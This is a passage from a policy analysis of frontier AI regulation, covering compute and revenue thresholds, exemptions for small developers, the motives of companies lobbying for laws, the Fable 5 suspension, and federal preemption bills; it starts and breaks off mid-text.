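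Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. D's 10^24 operations would exceed that threshold only if the original took less than 3×10^24. The combined total would then be less than 4×10^24, well below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. D could therefore take on a provider's basic duties by adapting a small model, but compute alone would not subject it to the systemic-risk duties. If D can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute, the threshold for becoming a provider is instead a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

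### The case for exempting small firms

Much compliance work is the same for a company of fifty people as for one of five thousand, so it takes a larger share of the smaller company's budget. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", and Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025. A size threshold postpones the cost of compliance until a company grows past it. Khan calls audits and pre-release evaluations a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier tier, which could protect start-ups or entrench incumbents, depending on where the threshold is and who pays.

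Small developers have also posed less risk, at least until recently. For several years, training with more compute produced more capable models, and researchers' "scaling laws" roughly predicted the gain. Big training runs also needed scarce chips and electricity, which regulators could track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how this let governments identify the companies building the most capable models and concentrate on them.

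In July 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had by then joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan estimated that the United States had five to ten such companies, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. Their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argues that few officials have the technical skill to supervise these companies, so spreading those officials over hundreds of minor developers would weaken supervision where it matters most.

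It is hard to check which developers exceed the compute threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that California's heavier duties would reach only those two companies. That count is almost certainly too low, since Anthropic already prepares documents to comply with SB 53. Epoch AI has to estimate compute from outside the companies, so its list will miss models whose developers disclose little.

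### Cheaper training and distillation

The link between training compute and danger has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, that could beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also do better when they have more computing power while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out.

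More efficient designs have the same effect. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn of the law firm Cravath, cites Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. They conclude that any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones. They also warn that a developer might stop training just short of the threshold and release a worse model to avoid regulation.

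A defender of the thresholds can reply that the leading models keep growing, so their developers will stay above any threshold set today. Exempt firms would reach a given capability later, after the leaders had tested for it and published what they found. That delay would give governments and software companies time to prepare. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it is a year behind the best one. If C reaches that capability with 5×10^25 operations, SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone.

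The threshold also matters within a company the law already covers. A's safety framework under SB 53 must cover its frontier models. If A distilled its largest model into a small one that took 10^25 operations to train, the small model would arguably fall outside the framework, however capable it was. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this by attaching duties to the developer and its activities as a whole.

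SB 53 also leaves out specialised models, because it applies only to models with broad training data and general abilities. A system trained only on genetic sequences would be exempt at any size. President Biden's 2023 order, now revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. None of the three state laws includes a similar provision.

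Which operations legislators decide to count can determine which developers are exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute goes into work after the initial training run. If a model took 1.1×10^26 operations in total and 15 percent came after the initial run, that run took about 9.4×10^25, and a rule that counted only the initial run would put the model below a 10^26 threshold. SB 53 avoids this by also counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not say whether to count compute spent on generating artificial training data or on a run that fails and has to restart. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated and discarded work would let developers hide large parts of their development from oversight.

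The same paper supports counting the computation used to train the "teacher" model in distillation. If C had trained its model on the outputs of A's model, adding A's 3×10^26 operations to C's own would take C far past California's threshold. But SB 53 counts only the computation a developer has itself used, so C's total would exclude A's operations. New York's original clause would have covered some distilled models directly. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped it because another technique could soon produce small, powerful models without distillation. That is a reason to broaden the clause, but the final Act contains no broader version. Anthropic's framework addresses distillation indirectly, by having developers watch for unauthorised attempts to distil their models and giving them a channel for reporting those attempts to the government and to one another.

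### Start-ups with money but little revenue

Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI laboratory can build, because investors can pay for a very large training run years before the company has much to sell. It also lags, so if B's sales jumped from $50 million to $5 billion in 2027, SB 53's heavier duties would not apply until 2028. They would apply sooner if a large company bought control of B, but a minority investment of any size would probably leave B in the light tier.

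The simplest fix is to measure spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one, which also removes the lag. Anthropic's June framework uses the same figure as an alternative to revenue. ARI's $100 million threshold is lower but counts only training spending, so B would qualify if it spent a fifteenth of its research budget on training runs.

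Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would replace the compute threshold with a spending threshold. One advantage is that companies already track their spending. Another is that the group of firms with billion-dollar research budgets changes more slowly than the technology. The test would cover B and the maker of o1-mini, but not C, which spends $300 million. Spending and compute tests both assume that dangerous capability is expensive, so cheaper training undermines both.

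### Foreign developers and open weights

The rules can also cover developers based abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, including by offering it for download, and the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to open models too. New York's Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no such limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers outside California.

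Even so, the American thresholds would exempt C for reasons unrelated to its nationality. A Californian company that downloaded C's model and offered it to customers wouldn't be a frontier developer either, because it trained nothing. Neither company would have a duty to test the model for catastrophic risks. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would go further, covering a model that cost over $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters were thinking of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train.

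Covering a foreign developer is easier than making it comply. A state attorney general has little power over a company with no staff or assets in the United States, and once people have downloaded a model's weights, no order to the developer can recall the copies. The EU can at least threaten to shut a company out of a large market, but that also does little about copies already downloaded. A better threshold helps less with this objection than with the others. Anthropic partly concedes the point in the second half of its framework, which proposes public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, "wherever the capability originates".

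### Capability tests and yearly reviews

Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons against using direct tests for dangerous abilities to decide which developers the law covers. Researchers do not agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them, and those properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to observe. Worse, if finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look.

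By contrast, a company can estimate compute in advance. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize the use of compute, but they agree that the law needs clear criteria and that a qualitative test with many parts would discourage innovation.

Both Anthropic and ARI would therefore leave a capability test for later. ARI wants the regulator to develop one with help from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU already has a version, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This weakens developers' incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities, because the decision does not depend on their own tests. Designation would also be the most direct way to cover a firm like C if the threshold were higher, or an even smaller developer with an unusually dangerous model. The drawback is less certainty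 for small companies, which could not rule out designation just by keeping their training runs small.

The remaining fix is to update the thresholds regularly. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, and the EU's Commission can already amend its threshold without a new Act. The American states have left that power to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that state's first by the start of 2029.

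California's review has a narrower purpose than the objections call for. The department must keep the definitions focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" developers. As the leading models grow, following that instruction would tend to raise the compute threshold, exempting more firms even as cheaper training made their models more capable. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature any finding that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law contains only a legislative finding that such developers may pose that risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

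## Why would a company ask for a law that binds it?

When Anthropic proposed a size threshold for covered developers, it was also proposing which competitors would share its burden. There are at least six common explanations of what a company gains from requesting a law that binds it. Several could be true of the same company, but they lead to different expectations about what it will ask for.

| Explanation | What the company should ask for | What would count against it |
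|---|---|---|
| It believes the risks are serious | Duties that reduce risk, even if they cost it more than its rivals | Trying to weaken the duties that bind it most |
| It fears that careless rivals will undercut it | Equal duties for every strong rival, with penalties that hurt | Accepting token penalties or a gap for a strong rival |
| It wants to raise rivals' costs | Duties that it already meets and challengers do not | Helping rivals to pay for compliance |
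| It wants to head off a stricter law | Modest rules, offered when tougher ones are close | Asking for more when no tougher law is near |
| It wants predictable rules | One regulator with published criteria | Opposing a rule that is strict but clear |
| It wants to look responsible | Visible requests, timed for customers, investors or staff | Expensive lobbying that few people notice |

Sincere belief is the hardest of these motives to test, because a company can profess it without giving anything up. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models. One thought that some companies might sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies wanted to codify what they already did, so that they could avoid new spending while their competitors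 had to catch up.

Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of its motives than what it says. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. But the pause may also have had a commercial reason. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, argued in a post that developers face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. After the Hugging Face breach, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post.

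### The undercutting problem as a game

A company that sincerely fears the risks still has to compete with companies that may not. Lawfare calls this a race to the bottom, in which the incentive to ship products quickly may override investment in safety. A simple game shows why such a company might want a law.

Suppose two firms, X and Y, each decide whether to use safeguards that take time and money. The numbers are invented profits, with X's first.

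| | Y uses safeguards | Y skips them |
|---|---|---|
| X uses safeguards | 8, 8 | 4, 9 |
| X skips them | 9, 4 | 6, 6 |

X earns more by skipping safeguards, whatever Y does. If Y uses them, X earns 9 by skipping them and 8 by using them. If Y skips them, X earns 6 by skipping them and 4 by using them. Y faces the same payoffs, so both skip safeguards and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had used them. Two firms that cared only about profit would therefore welcome a law that required both to use safeguards.

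A penalty for skipping safeguards changes the result. Without one, a firm gains 1 by skipping them if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival is careless, so a penalty above 2 makes using safeguards the better choice either way. With a penalty of 3, a firm that skips safeguards earns 6 against a careful rival and 3 against a careless one, while a firm that uses them earns 8 and 4. Both firms therefore use safeguards and earn 8, and neither pays the penalty.

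With a penalty between 1 and 2, each firm prefers to be careful only if the other is careful. A voluntary pledge could then work if the firms trusted each other. With no penalty, each would gain by breaking the pledge.

These figures assume that the regulator catches every offender. If it caught one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20. A company that feared undercutting should therefore care a lot about the size of fines. Yet Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whose maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue. That fits the undercutting explanation poorly, unless Anthropic expected bad publicity to hurt violators more than fines would, or thought it could get nothing stronger.

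Sacks in effect disputes the numbers in the table when he says the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. If a company that skipped safeguards alone earned 7 instead of 9, X would use safeguards whenever it trusted Y to do the same, and the case for a statute would be much weaker. Sacks also called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly that could slow down without anyone's permission.

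The two companies might still need to coordinate, but an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow government waiver covering some safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and antitrust experts said existing doctrine already allowed coordination to prevent catastrophes, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A statute would avoid much of the problem because each firm would be obeying the law instead of following an agreement with its competitor.

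### An exempt third competitor

Now suppose a third firm, Z, is exempt from the law and so skips safeguards. Z takes customers from both X and Y, but it takes more from a careful firm than from a careless one, because a careless firm can match its speed. Suppose Z lowers a careful firm's payoff by 3 and a careless firm's by 1.

| | Y uses safeguards | Y skips them |
|---|---|---|
| X uses safeguards | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
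| X skips them | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

The penalty now has to exceed 4, because a firm with a careless rival earns 1 if it is careful and 5 if it is careless too. Even if the penalty works, X and Y each earn 5, the same as without the law. If Z reduced a careful firm's earnings by 4, X and Y would each earn 4 with the law and 5 without it, giving them a reason to lobby against it. The public would also get less protection, since Z's models would still lack safeguards.

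If Z is too weak to take many customers, the first table still roughly holds, and X and Y lose little by exempting it. A company that fears being undercut should therefore want the law to cover its strongest rivals and should not mind exempting small ones, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for. Such a company should also want a lower threshold once cheaper training lets small firms compete.

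Chinese developers are the hardest case, because an American law may not reach them. This is why Sacks warns that China will win if Washington tests and approves models before release. But competition from trailing developers also weakens his advice that the leaders simply slow down. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that supports him, estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their lead by pausing alone for much longer than that.

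Companies also use the undercutting argument to ask for something softer than a law. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September that evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could avoid a "race to the bottom". In the game, an industry standard has no effect unless a firm would lose more than it gains by breaking it.

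### Rules that cost rivals more

The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason to distrust a company that asks for regulation. He argued in 1971, as Wei and colleagues summarise it, that established firms support strict rules such as licensing because these keep out new competitors.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm may prefer raising a competitor's costs to cutting its own prices. A firm that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money now in the hope of making it back later. Raising the competitor's costs may be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because a rival with higher costs produces less, so the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The strategy is profitable if it raises the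 price the dominant firm can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

Suppose a safety law costs every covered developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. This figure is also invented.

| Annual revenue | Cost under a uniform rule | Cost if the law exempts firms below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
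| $50 million | 40% | None |

A uniform rule favours the larger company. It could recover its $20 million cost by raising prices 0.1%, if it kept its customers. If the law drove out enough competition to allow a 0.2% increase, the company would gain $20 million after covering that cost.

An exemption spares the smallest firm but leaves the heaviest burden on the mid-sized challenger, whose compliance costs take up 40 times as large a share of revenue as the giant's. A developer that grew from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would also cross the threshold and take on $20 million in compliance costs, as much as it had added in sales. A company that wanted to hold back its nearest challengers could therefore support an exemption for start-ups.

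Measuring the burden against revenue overstates it for some firms, though. If regulation cost a start-up $20 million a year, that would be 40% of its revenue if it earned $50 million, but only 1.3% of a $1.5 billion research budget. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed rejected the idea of regulatory barriers to entry for this reason, saying that it "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

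The traditional theory of raising rivals' costs also doesn't fit a yearly audit well. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory concerned variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. An audit is mostly a fixed cost. Serving one more customer doesn't become more expensive, so a smaller rival has little reason to raise prices or sell less. The audit helps a large company mainly by making a competitor leave the market or deterring one from entering. Critics of the companies' proposals therefore need to show that compliance would cost enough to keep competitors out.

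### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

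By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a proposal for a body to test and approve models before release, loosely modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture". The quotations come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is partisan in his favour.

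Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument in September. He said companies that sought regulation together with an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The FTC is one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, but Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Both statements can be true, because an incumbent has the most reason to want a barrier when entry is getting cheaper. But if competition was that fierce in August, the state laws already in force had not visibly suppressed it.

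Smaller developers have complained too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, described Amodei's antitrust proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a related complaint from smaller and open-source labs about the federal government's voluntary review of frontier models. The review appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers the work of a review, but it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

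The White House accord of September 2026 says it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time. The newsletter AI Central, which argues against the accord, says that all six signatories already have the controls it describes, while mid-sized and open-weight developers would have to build them. A law based on the accord would in effect be one that the signatories had written and already obeyed.

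Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem". Critics also suspect the companies want regulation to shield them from lawsuits. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company's draft bill would preserve the states' common law on liability.

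Clark has the stronger argument about start-ups, because SB 53's revenue test leaves few of them subject to its heavier duties. His argument is weaker for a challenger just above the threshold. It would also be weak if Congress made developers wait for approval, because an established company could keep selling its approved models while a challenger waited to launch its first.

The companies' accusers have interests of their own. In June, Gomez used a government order against Anthropic to argue that countries depend too heavily on a few big technology companies (*Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, 2026). His company, Cohere, is a Canadian alternative and would benefit if customers agreed. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, and *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes crying "capture" as a tactic for blocking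 regulation. Gomez and Sacks may still be right, but self-interest cannot settle the dispute because both sides have it.

Wei and colleagues also set a stricter test for capture than most of the accusers do, requiring that industry influence produce a policy that harms the public interest. Under this test, lobbying for a good law out of pure greed would not count as capture. Most of their interviewees worried about companies getting weak rules or none. The effect on market competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and one of those experts said that developers were not yet seeking barriers because they had not commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, as investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026.

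### Heading off a stricter law

A company may ask for a mild law because it fears a harsh one. Most research on this motive concerns voluntary programmes, but the same reasoning applies to mild laws. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Egorov and Harstad modelled a firm, activists and a regulator, and found that the firm regulates itself to forestall public regulation.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can prevent stricter regulation by acting voluntarily. In its experiments, voters, activists and government officials were shown companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

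Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argued in 2000 that self-regulation can leave society better off by saving transaction costs, such as the cost of fighting over a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which cites their work, cautions that public regulation might have brought larger benefits and that the company's effort has to be genuine.

The White House accord looks much like the programmes that worked best in those experiments. Its demands are modest, and most of the leading American developers signed it. It also came at a tense moment. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives". Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

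Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noticed that the companies were offering to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from that agency.

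Critics also said the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was too weak. Cimino replied that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law and that parts of it needed improvement. thezvi accepted that a company need not circulate its ideal law, but inferred from the draft that Anthropic would be content with a compromise thezvi considered unacceptable.

However, Anthropic's requests have grown from disclosure in 2025 to a power to block models in 2026. No strict federal law was close when it made the first request. Alberto recalls in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that Trump was warning against "foolish rules" for AI in July 2025. The threat from the states was more real, since New York's legislature had just passed its strict version of the RAISE Act. Fear of tougher state laws could explain why Anthropic asked for federal disclosure rules in 2025, but it doesn't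 explain as well why the company proposed much heavier duties a year later.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Without a statute, a company may still face sudden government orders. In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration planned an executive order under which officials would formally review new models before release. According to Alberto, Trump put off signing it in late May because he disliked parts of it, and the White House made the review voluntary. The order he signed on June 2 directed agencies to set up a scheme in which developers could give the government secure access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that officials may classify.

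Ten days later, on June 12, the government issued Anthropic a binding order to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most powerful models (Albergotti 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra guardrails. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

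Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The government said it had found a "jailbreak", a way for users to get around some of the guardrails. Anthropic replied that the flaw was not serious enough to justify such a drastic step. Albergotti pointed out that people have jailbroken every AI model. By that standard, the officials who suspended Anthropic's products could have suspended any developer's.

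In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that it could restore general access to Fable. The company promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company hoped this would become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry". Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors would have found it hard to value a company whose main product an official could shut down in one evening.

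Cimino said Anthropic's draft bill aims to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request, and the company would know the grounds and get a hearing. A binding law can therefore leave a developer with more freedom than it has under officials with broad emergency powers.

The suspension cannot be the original reason for Anthropic's request, though, because the company published its framework on June 10, two days before the directive arrived.

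The voluntary review also gave companies little certainty. In early August the White House briefed the largest developers on the details but kept the document private. The review reportedly covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Alberto made a similar point about the June order, arguing that if a company declined a review, officials would suspect it of hiding something.

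In July OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for a single federal review that would also cover Meta and xAI. A company loses a month if it submits to a 30-day review while its rival launches immediately, which is reason enough to ask for equal treatment. But a company that wanted to slow its rivals down would have just as much reason to make the same request. The Townhall column names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, because its open models are closing in on the leaders.

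### Investors, customers and staff

By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that their calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors, who might see the leaders as the safest bet. He thought this would also help build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. If he is right, this advantage would come from reputation, so the companies could benefit even if no law passed.

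Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought companies also benefit because talk of threats to humanity draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as the military use of AI. Regulation aimed at catastrophic risk would leave much of that business unaffected.

Frontier developers employ people who worry about what they are building, and publicly supporting regulation also gives those employees a reason to stay. An unhappy employee can do a company a lot of damage. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, but the post announcing his resignation drew 165 million views, according to the Townhall column.

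Asked about these motives, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a fair reply to the claim that the share sale fully explains its support for regulation, but the sale could still have affected how forcefully Anthropic called for it in September.

If reputation were the main motive, a company would likely support rules in public and resist them in private. Wei and colleagues say that many companies do this. OpenAI's conduct in 2023 fits, in that it asked the Senate for licensing while lobbying the EU for lighter duties.

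### Motives that the record cannot separate

A company that fears being undercut and one that wants to raise its rivals' costs would ask for almost the same law. Either would want it to cover Meta and xAI and could accept exemptions for firms too small to matter. One way to tell the motives apart is whether the company would still support the law if someone else paid its rivals' compliance costs, since only a company that feared undercutting would have a reason to. In its framework, Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, which counts a little against the view that it wants to burden its rivals. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had proposed that the largest developers pay most of the bill.

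It is also hard to tell whether a company wants a binding law because it believes AI is dangerous or because it fears that rivals will undercut it. A company that feared catastrophe might still refuse to slow down alone, because its rivals would take its place. Anthropic's decision to drop an earlier promise to pause unilaterally is therefore consistent with both deep concern and ordinary commercial caution.

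The company's evidence about the risks has the same ambiguity. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, models when firms will seek stricter standards for their own products and shows how firms can obtain those standards by choosing what scientific information to provide. Anthropic used its own model's success at finding software vulnerabilities as its main evidence that disclosure rules were no longer enough. The vulnerabilities can be real and the warning justified even if the company also gains from the resulting law.

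Investors' donations are weak evidence of their motives. The Townhall column treats it as suspicious that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic, also fund groups campaigning for AI safety, but people might well do both either because they think AI is dangerous or to protect their investment.

A company would usually support a single moderate standard whether it wanted predictable rules or wanted to avoid strict ones, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. Massachusetts provides some evidence, because its proposed evaluations would be demanding but would follow a fixed calendar. OpenAI opposed them and asked the state to copy Illinois. That suggests OpenAI cared about the burden as well as the uncertainty, although a company that wanted the same rules in every state would also have objected.

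## What would happen to state laws under the federal bills that companies support?

OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which would give two states the same rules. Congress could set uniform rules for all fifty at once, and it could also cancel stricter state rules through preemption. Stricter state rules would be forbidden if the federal law set a ceiling, but would stay in force if it set only a floor.

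Illinois will require one audit a year, while the Massachusetts Senate wants one audit and at least three evaluations. Suppose Congress required two audits a year. If that were a ceiling, states couldn't require more, so developers would face more scrutiny than Illinois will require but less than the Massachusetts Senate wants. If it were a floor, developers would face two audits everywhere, and Massachusetts could still add its evaluations. A company that says it supports strong federal rules could mean either a ceiling or a floor.

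### Why preemption is the main bargaining point

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, studied how Congress handled earlier technologies. It found that federal regulation is most likely when supporters of regulation can make a deal with companies that fear a growing number of state laws more than any single federal law. The best time is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are entrenched.

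State laws therefore matter outside the states that pass them, because companies may accept federal duties to get rid of state ones. If supporters of regulation agree to a federal law that imposes weak duties and bars stricter state laws, they lose that leverage, since states can no longer threaten to go further.

The industry argues for a federal ceiling on the basis of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group with ties to Google and Meta, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much CCIA assumes state laws slow adoption. It also covers state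 AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of the few that deal with frontier safety.

### Attempts to preempt without new duties

The first preemption proposals in Congress offered almost nothing in return. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. That November, congressional Republicans tried to add a preemption clause to the annual defence bill (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*), but that also failed.

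President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Neither step cancelled a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to cancel one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

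Legal pressure may weaken state laws even without a federal statute. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any court had ruled, though it may have had other reasons for doing so. Butler's group said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. xAI's lawsuit is better evidence of the company's attitude to state regulation than its near-silence on the frontier bills.

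### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit duties and the broadest limits on states would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

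Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft's duties were the best yet proposed at the federal level. But Bullock (2026) concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft as written would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

On July 23, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The government could also suspend a dangerous model. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, and their protections for children.

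Those three areas make up most of what the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover. Accounts differ on whether those existing laws would survive. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as overriding new state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, developers could spend months under neither set of rules.

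### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic took its own bill to Congress, and Politico published the text on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose their findings and have independent evaluators periodically examine the company and its models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them but could not tie the payment to the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

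Stopping a model would take four steps, which CNA and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe between them:

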